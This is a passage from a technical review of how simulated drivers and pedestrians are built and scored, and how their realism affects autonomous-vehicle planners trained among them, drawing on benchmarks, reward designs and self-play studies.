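For training a planner, the score's most important omission is how simulated people respond to unfamiliar driving. The entrant controls the ego vehicle as well as everyone else, and the score compares their behavior with what happened on the road. No outside planner tests the other agents by braking late or cutting in. Replaying the recording can therefore get the top score. Montali and colleagues suggest testing agents with planners that the entrant does not control. That would reveal collisions and other obvious failures, but the recordings would still not show how a real person would have reacted to the planner's driving.

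The challenge also leaves out anyone who arrives after the simulation begins. A child who runs out from behind a parked van would not appear unless the recording vehicle had already detected the child.

Rare behaviour has little effect on the score even when the recordings contain it. If one scene in a thousand includes a driver who fails to notice a red light, a model without such drivers loses at most 0.001 points overall. Several entrants in 2023 searched for simulations without collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that this can remove real behaviour, since distracted drivers exist and a poor planner should crash into some of them. Their dataset contains few such cases.

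Recordings can also mislead a model about why people act. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle cannot see. The data then contain a stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on them may learn to stop at random. These random stops may even raise the model's score, because the score compares how often things happen, regardless of why.

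The same researchers tried blocking simulated actions that broke safety rules, traffic laws or physical limits on movement. On a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K, this cut the collision rate from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent but lowered the realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7611. They recommend also counting collisions and violations among all moving agents, because the challenge scores only some agents.

Lu and colleagues approached variety differently, by building drivers whose style a developer can adjust. Their model scored 0.7145, well below the leaders, but it can produce a more cautious or slower driver on request. An early version appeared to respond about six times as strongly as the final one to a request for lower speed, because 76 per cent of the adjusted agents had nearly stopped. The researchers found the problem only by checking how many agents had stalled and how fast the rest were moving.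 The final version kept about 95 per cent of the recorded speed.

### Two thirds of the way to human

BehaviorBench, the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, includes Sim Agents scores for its simulated drivers. On its 1,000 most interactive scenes, randomly moving agents scored 0.41 and replayed human drivers 0.80. The raw scores make every driver look fairly human, because even random movement gets about half the maximum. Rescaling them so that random movement is 0 and the human recording is 1 gives a better comparison:

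rescaled score = (score − 0.41) / (0.80 − 0.41)

The last three columns below apply the same method to each group of features, using that group's own random and human scores.

| Driver | Original score | Rescaled score | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play with a simple reward (PPO) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
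| SMART | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Human recording | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The IDM drivers score two thirds of the way from random to human. They keep to their lanes and usually leave a sensible distance to the car ahead, so they score well on the map and interaction measures. They score worst on movement, where their lack of variety lowers their score. PPO drivers do even worse on movement. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same weakness in their self-play drivers, whose speeds and accelerations were unlike those in the recordings unless training included a penalty for departing from human driving.

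The interaction features measure spacing and collisions, so a simulated driver who follows the car ahead at a normal distance does well on them even if it would never let another car merge. The IDM's failure to make room for merging cars affects the score only in scenes where the recorded driver did make room, and only for the few seconds it took. The score therefore doesn't show that IDM drivers handle two thirds of interactions as people do.

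Some of these features barely separate good drivers from bad ones. In the 2023 challenge, an agent that moved at random had a likelihood of 0.734 for time to collision, compared with 0.881 for the human recording. The baseline scored as zero also matters, because almost any driver looks good compared with random movement.

The interaction features favour drivers that keep clear of others, even when they stray far from the recorded paths. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a very cautious driver that strayed an average of 14.1 metres from those paths, nearly twice as far as the IDM drivers. Yet it scored 0.80 for interaction before rescaling, above the IDM's 0.76 and close to SMART's 0.82. Of the three driving styles the researchers trained, it did best on collisions and time to collision, partly because it drove slowly and kept wide gaps. A planner that practised only with such drivers would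 meet little resistance when it cut in.

The table compares models of drivers only, so a developer cannot use it to choose a simulated pedestrian.

### Low error, missing courtesy

Researchers can look for particular habits instead of averaging over everything people do. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) did this with three models that predict where drivers will go, all trained on recordings from two US highways, US 101 and I-80. Each model received 3 seconds of movement and predicted the next 5.

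The researchers first measured the root mean square error, which resembles displacement error but gives extra weight to large misses. CSP-LSTM, a neural network that accounts for neighbouring cars, had the lowest error after 5 seconds, at 4.49 metres. IPBT, which proposes several paths and adjusts them to avoid collisions, had an error of 5.62 metres. BIP-KM, which works out each driver's likely goal and ignores all other vehicles, had an error of 6.21 metres.

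They then examined what happens when a car joins the highway from a slip road. The driver who would reach the merging point first at the current speed normally goes first. The merging car's lead is:

lead = (highway car's distance / its speed) − (merging car's distance / its speed)

If the highway car is 60 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second and the merging car is 30 metres away at 15, the merging car leads by 1 second. All three models reproduced the human pattern almost exactly, including BIP-KM, which predicts each car as if the others did not exist. Cars that keep roughly their present speed will produce the pattern, so it is poor evidence that a model captures interaction. A useful test has to include something that a model without interaction would get wrong.

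Courtesy lane changes are a better candidate. On US 101, highway drivers were more likely to move over when they and a merging car would otherwise have arrived within a second of each other. The difference was statistically significant over the 5 seconds before the merge, and none of the models reproduced it. CSP-LSTM, the model with the lowest error, predicted the fewest lane changes near the slip roads on both US 101 and the more crowded I-80, where it also did badly at keeping cars apart.

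The evidence about courtesy itself is fairly weak. The researchers looked at five time windows on each of two highways, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant (p = 0.037). One such result among ten could easily be chance. They also counted every lane change as potentially courteous, although some drivers may have moved over for their own benefit.

The study also used only each model's most probable path, so a model that correctly gave every driver a 20 per cent chance of changing lane would appear never to predict a lane change. Taking several samples from each model would be fairer. Still, the study shows that a model can predict positions comparatively well while rarely producing a manoeuvre that people make regularly. Most drivers stay in their lane most of the time, so missing the lane changes adds little to the average error.

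### Where accuracy matters

No model will match people in every respect, so a developer has to decide which differences are acceptable. Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that accuracy matters most in the aspects of behaviour that strongly affect whether an interaction is safe, efficient and satisfactory to the person.

A model of pedestrians can be wrong about what people prefer to do or about what they can do. If it leads a car to expect something a pedestrian dislikes, such as hurrying, the encounter becomes unpleasant, but if the car expects something the pedestrian cannot do, such as reacting instantly, someone may get hurt.

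The required accuracy therefore depends on the situation. Markkula and Dogar think a simple model may be enough for following another car if the model's speeds and braking stay within human ranges. It should sometimes react late or brake too hard, because a planner that never encounters such lapses may not learn to drive defensively. Merging requires much more, because the simulated drivers need consistent goals and have to signal their intentions and respond to others' signals. The required accuracy also differs among three human characteristics.

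**Reaction time** matters a great deal when vehicles are close together. If an ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second and brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 15 metres for every second the following driver takes to react. With a 12-metre gap, a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1 second hits the ego vehicle, so a 0.3-second error in the driver model determines whether the simulation produces a crash. With a 30-metre gap, both drivers stop in time and the same error doesn't change the outcome.

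Errors in modelling **gap acceptance** matter most when the decision is close. Nearly any pedestrian will cross if a car is 10 seconds away, and nearly any will wait if it is 1 second away. A one-second error in the shortest gap a simulated pedestrian accepts does little harm in either case, but in between it can reverse who goes first. Suppose a pedestrian steps out when a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from the crossing. If the car brakes at once, it can stop by slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the planner predicted that the pedestrian would wait and the car brakes a second late, it has only 10 metres left and must brake twice as hard.

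**Gait** seems less important, because a planner that receives only positions and speeds has no data on how a pedestrian's legs move. Walking speed matters, since crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.9 seconds at 1.2 metres per second but 2.3 seconds at 1.5. Detailed leg movement would matter for testing cameras, or for a system that uses posture to predict when someone will step into the road.

Yet the Leeds crossing study gives a reason to doubt this conclusion about gait. Its simulated pedestrian always went first unless the researchers limited how the pedestrian and driver could move, for example by letting the pedestrian change speed only between steps. They removed both sets of limits together, so the result does not isolate the effect of walking. But it suggests that how people step can affect who goes first, even if the planner receives no information about their legs.

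Markkula and Dogar acknowledge that developers cannot reliably tell in advance which aspects of behaviour an interaction depends on, and that finding out is itself a research problem. They suggest starting with encounters between people and asking how far one aspect could be simplified before the outcome changed noticeably. Researchers can then remove that aspect from a model and test the result, both in simulation and with real people interacting with simulated ones. Results from simulation alone may be unreliable, because the rest of the model may be wrong too.

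Training on more data does not avoid the problem. A machine-learned model may reproduce the important behaviour, but its average error and overall realism score do not show which behaviour that is. Which behaviour is important can also depend on the planner. A poor model of reaction time can be acceptable for a planner that always keeps 30 metres from the car behind, but not for one that merges into 12-metre gaps.

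## Training the planner among them

In each training cycle, the program chooses a scene, fills it with simulated people, lets the planner drive, scores the drive and adjusts the planner's policy. Occasionally, the developer tests the planner among simulated agents that were not used in training. The choices made at each step affect how the planner behaves around real people.

### Choosing a scene and its people

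Scenes can come from recordings or from a generator. Recorded scenes have realistic traffic, but unusual situations are scarce and Waymo's scenes last only about nine seconds. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used artificial maps for their system, GigaFlow. They stretched, skewed and mirrored eight maps into 128 variants and placed up to 150 road users on them at random. These scenes need no recordings and last up to six minutes, but their mix of situations may not match a real city's.

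A planner can learn bad habits from small details of a scene. Because reinforcement learning gives earlier rewards more weight, a planner stuck at a long red light may get a higher total reward by running it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, and report that the planner still waited at longer ones in tests.

The program then gives each simulated person traits, such as walking speed or willingness to jaywalk. Developers usually hide these traits from the planner, which must either infer them from how each person moves or drive in a way that suits the mix of people it has encountered.

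### Driving and scoring

During the drive, the planner and the simulated people act in turn at fixed intervals. Longer intervals make training faster but reactions slower. In training, GigaFlow's agents decide every 0.3 seconds, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time.

The score can combine many small rewards or use one main reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining many can teach planners to stay stopped at traffic lights. A popular reward called Roach gives points at every moment for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there gets full points for speed. Some planners therefore learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

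CaRL's own reward is simpler:

reward at each step = percentage of the route completed × soft penalties − T

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward while the car is, for example, speeding. Colliding or running a red light ends the drive and sets T to 1. The car earns points for progress along the route, up to 100 for the whole route, so waiting at a green light earns nothing.

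With this reward, the loss from a crash depends mainly on how much of the route is left. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the planner loses 91 points for a crash a tenth of the way along and 2 points for one with 1 per cent to go, even though the pedestrian is hurt equally in both.

### Updating the policy

Most of the planners in this section learn with PPO, the algorithm behind several of the simulated drivers. A second neural network, the critic, estimates how much reward the planner can expect from each situation. The update then uses the difference, called the advantage:

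advantage = reward obtained − reward the critic expected

If the critic predicts 12 points as the car nears a crossing, and braking leads to 15, braking has an advantage of 3 and becomes more probable. PPO limits how far one update can change the probabilities, so a few lucky drives cannot drastically alter the policy.

Which reward works better can depend on the number of examples in each update. In Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA tests with 256 examples per update, the planner trained with the Roach reward got a driving score of 34 out of 100, and the one trained with a simple reward got 21. With 1,024 examples, the simple-reward planner scored 38 and the Roach planner only 2, because it had barely learned to start moving. Larger updates let many simulators run in parallel, and CaRL, which uses the simple reward, scored 64 after 300 million training steps.

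Most driving is uneventful and has an advantage close to zero. GigaFlow discards these moments, about 80 per cent of the total, which more than doubles its training speed. The planner then learns mainly from surprises. If flaws in the simulated people cause some of those surprises, discarding the uneventful moments may give the flaws extra influence.

### Agents held back for testing

If a planner does well only among its training partners, it has learned their habits rather than how to drive in general. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 on a nuPlan test with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM traffic, so a learned planner can move between these kinds of traffic with almost no loss. The best earlier learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 1.7 points lower than CaRL in replayed traffic and 7.9 lower in IDM traffic, so its own score dropped by about 7 points between the two.

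However, the switch changes only the cars, because nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists always replay recordings. The test is also fairly easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score.

Cornelisse and colleagues found a larger effect of training partners, with each kind of driver having fewer collisions in the traffic it had trained in. Drivers trained only among replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tests with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the same policy drove every car. Drivers trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human driving caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of tests with replayed traffic and 0.2 per cent among copies.

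### Fixed, learning and varied partners

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one agent learns while the others replay recordings or follow hand-written rules. These other agents behave consistently, so the planner has a stable problem to learn and a developer can trace what went wrong.

In the second arrangement, the other agents learn too. *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early version in which a car and a pedestrian learn independently. The main attraction is that encounters get harder without anyone designing them, because the traffic becomes more competent as the planner improves. *TerraZero* (2026) explains this effect for self-play.

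A third option is to vary the population. In *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave background drivers different personality settings and reported that this improved the ego vehicle's performance and ability to generalise.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agents | steady target, easy to inspect | the planner exploits their quirks |
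| Agents that learn alongside | difficulty rises with the planner's skill | habits that only the partners share |
| Varied population | no single style to rely on | the mix may leave out real people, or include too many odd ones |

Developers can combine these. GigaFlow, for example, uses a varied population in which nearly everyone learns.

### Habits that only the partners share

Joint training rewards any convention that both sides follow, whether or not real people follow it. Suppose a car on a side road meets a car on a main road and, as in the earlier game of chicken, waiting loses 2 points and a collision loses 100. For the side-road car, going first is better than waiting only if main-road drivers give way more than 98 per cent of the time.

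If nearly all main-road cars give way, side-road cars learn to go, and main-road cars then have good reason to keep giving way. The opposite convention is just as stable. Traffic law requires one of the two, but training may produce either. If human main-road drivers gave way only one time in ten, a planner that had learned to go first from the side road would lose 90 points on average by doing so, unless it noticed in time that the other car was not slowing.

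Sisask and colleagues saw something like this in Tartu, where they staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between two cars running the same self-play policy. In each encounter, a line on the road required one car to give way. The cars never collided, but the one with priority gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the line from the cars changed who gave way in only one encounter. The cars were evidently using some other way to settle who went first, which a human driver would have no reason to know.

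One remedy is to penalise the planner for departing from human driving. *TerraZero* objects that this keeps the planner close to the recorded behaviour and stops self-play from exploring beyond it.

### One car and twelve jaywalkers

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car together with 12 pedestrians. Their map is 120 metres square, with a crossroads, a T-junction and six pedestrian crossings. The pedestrians share a policy that only chooses between going and waiting. A script plans their routes, and a random draw determines whether someone who goes will jaywalk:

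chance of jaywalking = 0.25 × τ

Each pedestrian's τ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the chance averages 12.5 per cent. The car never receives τ. The critic receives it, but the car needs the critic only during training.

The car earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 in a collision, with smaller penalties for speeding near people on the road. Pedestrians earn points for progress and lose 25 in a collision. They also get 0.3 points for waiting when a car approaches fast.

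The researchers tested each car in 500 runs of up to 50 seconds. Four untrained cars, including two that followed hand-written rules, reached 11 to 35 per cent of their goals and collided in 25 to 39 per cent of runs. These are weak baselines, since even the one that braked for pedestrians could not steer around them. A car trained among scripted pedestrians, who never wait, is a more useful comparison.

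| Car trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted pedestrians | Learning pedestrians | 65% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 76% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Learning pedestrians | 78% | 14% |

Aryan and colleagues report that joint training cut collisions by 30 per cent. That figure compares the first row with the last, so both the car and the pedestrians differ. When the cars are tested with the same pedestrians, the jointly trained car's advantage is 4 points among scripted pedestrians and 2 among learning ones. Differences that small could be due to chance in 500 runs. The improvement in reaching the goal is much clearer.

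The researchers describe the pedestrians' waiting as cooperation that emerged from training, although pedestrians are rewarded directly for waiting. The car could also learn to approach too fast, because pedestrians wait for fast cars. It does not seem to rely much on their waiting, since its collision rate rose only from 14 to 16 per cent among pedestrians who never waited.

Jaywalkers made 13 per cent of crossings but were involved in 62 per cent of collisions. Within 3 metres of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 metres per second, close to its top speed of 8.3, compared with 5.4 near people on crossings. But removing jaywalking lowered the collision rate only from 16 to 15 per cent, so jaywalking cannot be the main reason the car hit people so often. When half the pedestrians jaywalked, the rate rose to 28 per cent.

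The experiment used one invented map and an invented jaywalking rate, and nobody compared the simulated pedestrians with real ones. The car hit someone in one out of seven 50-second runs, which is far too often for it to be usable, and Aryan and colleagues present the rate only as a relative improvement. Their results suggest that pedestrians who learn can make better training partners than pedestrians who never wait, but do not show that human-like pedestrians make better partners than other kinds.

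### Adversarial agents

Ordinary pedestrians seldom dash out at the last moment, so a planner may get little practice responding when they do. Adversarial agents are simulated people that developers design or train to cause trouble. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example, the "suicidal pedestrian" of Yang and colleagues (2023), which learns to collide with the car.

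*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to drivers. The researchers first train an adversarial driver, then freeze its policy and train the ego vehicle against it. The adversarial conditions include tailgating at half a metre, sudden braking and unsafe lane changes. When the ego vehicle escapes, they add the encounter to a library that helps a language model write new scenes. Zhang and colleagues report a 30 per cent improvement in avoiding obstacles.

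Keeping only the encounters with a successful escape also ensures that each one has a solution, which matters because a planner learns little from a crash that no driver could have avoided. *Pictura* (2026) mentions a similar approach, in which a "teacher" proposes situations that are difficult but solvable.

Adversarial scenes can expose faults in real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two generated scenes that researchers staged on a closed road, 15 times each. In 11 runs of the first scene, the test vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. In 9 runs of the second, it failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn. The researchers had limited the test vehicle's speed to make the tests safer.

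Training with too many adversarial agents makes the planner overestimate ordinary risk. Suppose it loses 1 point for slowing down for a person at the kerb and 1,000 points for hitting someone who steps out. Slowing is then worthwhile if more than one person in 1,000 steps out. If only one real pedestrian in 10,000 does so, the car should normally keep going. But if one in 20 steps out in training, the planner scores best by slowing for everybody, unless it can tell from their movement which ones are likely to step out.

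A developer could correct for this by giving each adversarial encounter about one five-hundredth of its normal weight in the update, or could use adversarial agents only for testing.

Wang and colleagues, mainly at the University of Leeds, measured this kind of distortion in CARLA. They tuned the distance at which a simple rule-based car makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian. Their human-like pedestrian model, COMMOTIONS, includes the limits of perception, movement and decision-making, and varies from person to person. Among 100 simulated individuals, they found eight who sometimes had a close encounter, meaning that the car and the pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart.

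They tuned the car separately on three sets of the same size. The first contained these risky encounters, the second contained random encounters with COMMOTIONS pedestrians, and the third contained encounters with a rule-based jaywalker that may dash, freeze in the road or turn back. The goal was to lose as little time as possible without close encounters or hard braking. They then tested every version on the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals.

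| Car tuned on | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost | Smallest time between car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 83% | 0.12 s | 1.05 s |
| Risky human-like encounters | 17% | 0.05 s | 1.80 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 11% | 0.04 s | 1.23 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalker | 38% | 0.25 s | 1.62 s |

Tuning against the jaywalker made the car safe but overcautious. It braked too early and lost five times as much time as the car tuned on risky human-like encounters. Tuning on random human-like encounters gave the smoothest driving, but the car still came close to hitting someone in some of them. Tuning on the most dangerous moments from a human-like model gave the best balance.

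The test favoured the human-like sets because it used the same pedestrian model and included the eight risky individuals. The difference in lost time was also only a fifth of a second per encounter.

### Learning without human examples

GigaFlow is the best argument that planners can be trained without human-like agents. It uses no recordings of human driving and no model of how people behave. One neural network with about 6 million parameters controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in self-play. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

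The variety comes from reward conditioning. At the start of each run, every agent receives its own random reward weights, which the network takes as input.

| Part of the reward | Range |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 points |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 point |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration, per step | 0 to 0.1 points |
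| Preferred position in the lane | up to 0.5 m either side of the centre |

A collision at 10 metres per second therefore takes 1 point from one agent and 4 from another. Agents cannot see one another's weights, so each has to be ready for a neighbour that loses few points for crashing. A developer can later choose a cautious or aggressive driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. Up to 5 per cent of the agents also sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake suddenly for no reason.

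Random weights do not guarantee equally varied behaviour, as Sisask and colleagues found when they checked their own version. Pairs of drivers with very low collision penalties made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions, so that penalty clearly mattered. But the penalty for hitting the edge of the road made a difference only up to a quarter of its maximum, above which drivers avoided the edge equally well.

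GigaFlow's planner then beat the best earlier planners on three benchmarks without training on any of them.

| Benchmark | GigaFlow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, with IDM traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, with IDM traffic | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the score used for the Waymax figures. The planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged five to be both avoidable and the planner's fault. In a separate test among copies of itself, with every agent set to drive safely, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

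The argument is that a planner that can handle thousands of strange driving styles can also handle real people, whose behaviour is just one more style. Developers could then focus on variety and scale instead of studying how people cross roads. This works only if the random styles include some close enough to how real people behave, and if avoiding crashes with people is enough to count as driving acceptably around them.

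### What the benchmarks leave out

The simulated people in these benchmarks follow simple rules or recorded paths, so they can't object to the planner's driving. nuPlan's score covers collisions, progress, speed, keeping to the road and the passenger's comfort, but not whether a pedestrian felt able to cross.

GigaFlow's training also gives little reason to expect the planner to drive considerately around pedestrians. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of GigaFlow's agents share the same vehicle physics and the same way of choosing destinations, so its pedestrians in effect move like very small cars. *SHRED* describes training that gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and destinations.

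GigaFlow scored 0.62 for realism in the 2023 Sim Agents test, where recorded human driving scored 0.72 and agents that never moved scored 0.50. A simpler program controlled the pedestrians in that test, so the result isn't evidence that GigaFlow's own pedestrians are realistic.

The Tartu experiment shows that a planner can rarely collide and still often fail to give way to pedestrians. One of Sisask and colleagues' planners collided with cars and pedestrians in CARLA about as rarely as GigaFlow's, although it did much worse overall. It stopped in only 39 per cent of 64 tests with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking, it gave way in 85 per cent of tests, usually by driving past behind them, and cut across in front in the other 15 per cent. Its reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. GigaFlow's planner is larger and had far more practice, so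 it might do better, but its benchmark scores cannot show whether it does.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work took place in simulation, and that moving the planner to real vehicles will need further techniques.

### Direct evidence for human-like agents

A direct test would train the same planner twice, with the same reward and the same amount of practice, once among human-like agents and once among cruder ones. Real pedestrians and drivers would then encounter both versions without knowing which one they were facing. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

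Wang and colleagues come closest, because they changed only the pedestrians used for tuning. But they tuned a single number in a rule-based planner and tested it with simulated pedestrians.

Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play drivers caused fewer collisions with replayed human traffic when they were trained with a penalty for departing from human driving. However, the same policy controlled each driver and its partners, so the penalty made both more human-like. The drivers may have improved because they trained among human-like partners, because the penalty pushed them to imitate people, or for both reasons.

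Better evidence supports the general claim that training partners affect a planner's habits. In Crosato and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a car learned to brake for pedestrians only if it first trained with a reckless pedestrian, which was then replaced by a cautious, more human-like one. The most realistic partner is therefore not always the best one to start with.

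## How errors in the simulated people become errors in the planner

If simulated people behave differently from real ones, a planner trained among them will learn some behaviors that are wrong on the road. These errors don't show up in the simulation because the behaviors work there. A difference between simulated and real people does harm when it changes the planner's decisions.

### Going first

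Suppose the ego vehicle and another road user are heading for the same narrow space. Going first saves the planner 3 points if the other party yields. It costs 20 points if they don't, averaged over hard stops, near misses and the occasional collision. Waiting earns nothing. If people yield with probability p:

average reward for going first = 3p − 20(1 − p)

This equals zero when p is 20/23, so going first pays only if people yield more than about 87 per cent of the time.

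| Simulated people yield | Real people yield | Planner learns to | Average in simulation | Average on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | go | +1.85 | +1.85 |
| 95% | 80% | go | +1.85 | −1.60 |
| 80% | 95% | wait | 0 | 0 (going would earn 1.85) |
| 99% | 90% | go | +2.77 | +0.70 |

A planner trained in a simulation where 95 per cent of people yield learns to go. If only 80 per cent yield on real streets, going loses an average of 1.6 points per encounter. If the two rates are reversed, the planner learns to wait when it should go, and gives up an average of 1.85 points per encounter. If 99 per cent yield in the simulation and 90 per cent on real streets, the simulation overstates the reward for going, but going is still the right decision.

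An overconfident planner makes hard stops and has near misses on the road that never occurred in simulation. Excessive waiting is harder to notice because it causes few crashes. The car loses time, queues form behind it, and people wave it through.

### Drivers who always stop

Fu and colleagues tested a close version of this example in Waymax. They compared planners trained among IDM drivers, which brake for the ego vehicle, with planners trained among replayed drivers, which cannot. They measured how often each planner collided in both kinds of traffic.

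| Trained among | Collisions with IDM drivers | Collisions with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IDM drivers | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Replayed drivers | 4.9% | 8.7% |

Fu and colleagues believe that the first planners exploited the IDM drivers. A driver who always stops gives the planner little reason to learn to avoid collisions. Some collisions with replayed cars were probably unavoidable, but the planners trained in replayed traffic faced the same difficulty and collided about a third as often. The planners were deliberately simple, and better ones might exploit simulated drivers less, or do so more skilfully.

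IDM cars can also yield too rarely. In one junction example from Peng and colleagues, an IDM car always takes the right of way where their learned driver yields. A developer therefore has to compare yielding rates separately for each kind of encounter, because the overall average could be correct even if simulated drivers always stop in one place and never stop in another.

The Aalto pedestrian, which collided with a vehicle in 7.5 per cent of its simulated crossings, could make a planner too cautious or not cautious enough. If the pedestrian steps out too often, the planner will learn to wait too much. But the 7.5 per cent overstates the risk that a planner would hit it. Wang and colleagues had set the traffic not to yield, so a planner that brakes would avoid many of these collisions. Each crossing can also involve several cars, so the risk from any one car is lower. In slower, lighter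 traffic where drivers often gave way, the same pedestrian had a low collision risk even before retraining.

The non-yielding traffic may also have taught the simulated pedestrian to wait at a marked crossing when a real person would start walking. A planner could then learn to go first. To find out which error is larger, a developer could drive a scripted car towards the simulated pedestrian at several speeds and compare how often the pedestrian waits with how often real people do.

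### Recorded traffic

Log replay may reproduce exactly the proportion of people who yield, but the planner cannot learn what makes a person yield, because the replayed people don't react to it.

In *SimNet* (2021), Bergamini, Ye and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of recordings to move the other road users one step at a time, so that they could react. When they put a stationary car in front of a moving one, the simulated driver avoided it in 97 per cent of tests, while a driver replayed from the recordings never did. They then tested a planner trained by imitation in both simulated and replayed traffic and counted its errors.

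| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Collision from behind | 60 | 2 |
| Collision at the side | 4 | 9 |
| Collision at the front | 2 | 2 |
| Passive driving | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were artefacts of replay, but others came from a real fault in the planner, which had not moved off at a green light. In SimNet the car behind stops, so this fault counts as passive driving instead of a rear collision.

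That change of category can explain at most 58 of the 92 extra cases of passive driving. Bergamini and colleagues found in individual scenes that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it were stationary. It had apparently learned from recordings that drivers move off when their neighbours do, and treated their movement as a reason to go, an error called causal confusion. Log replay doesn't reveal this fault because the neighbouring cars always move at the recorded moment, which prompts the planner to start.

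SimNet's drivers had also learned by imitation and had the same fault, so everyone at the junction could end up waiting for everyone else. A real driver stuck behind them would eventually sound the horn or pull round, so the count of 124 probably includes some standoffs that would not last on a real street.

Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) repeats the comparison with the software that drives the company's robotaxis. Its reactive agents eliminated 86.5 per cent of the collisions that occurred in ordinary scenes under log replay. Not all of those collisions were necessarily artefacts, because the agents were penalised in training for colliding or coming too close, and may avoid crashes that a real driver would not. The agents' aggressiveness setting can also make a large difference to how safe a planner appears. In a separate test on crowded scenes, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle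 was 2.1 per cent with the most conservative agents, 3.8 per cent at the default setting and 15.6 per cent with the most aggressive.

Some developers still prefer log replay for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a planner at every step for staying close to the human driver's path. If the other cars reacted to the planner, that path might no longer be sensible, and the reward would punish good driving. This is a fair reason to use replay with that reward, but the reward ties the planner to what one driver did.

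Reactive traffic seems to help training modestly when the agents are good enough. In *SimScale* (2025), switching from replayed to reactive traffic raised the driving score of one version of a planner from 43.7 to 44.4 and that of another from 45.6 to 46.7, with 15 per cent fewer simulated examples. Fu and colleagues' planners, however, did better with replay than with IDM drivers. A developer should therefore not assume that every reactive agent is better for training than a recording.

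### Two cooks in one kitchen

In Tartu, copies of one policy settled who went first at junctions by a convention that human drivers would have had no reason to know. Carroll and colleagues studied this problem seven years earlier in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup on a plate. Both receive the same points, so they do best if they divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

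Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses a route because its best joint outcome is worth 8 points, but the person makes a different move and both get 1.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, collected about 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts. They used half of the games to build a simple imitation of a human player as a training partner, and the other half to build a separate human proxy for testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human proxy. Agents trained with the imitation did considerably better with the proxy than the self-play agents did.

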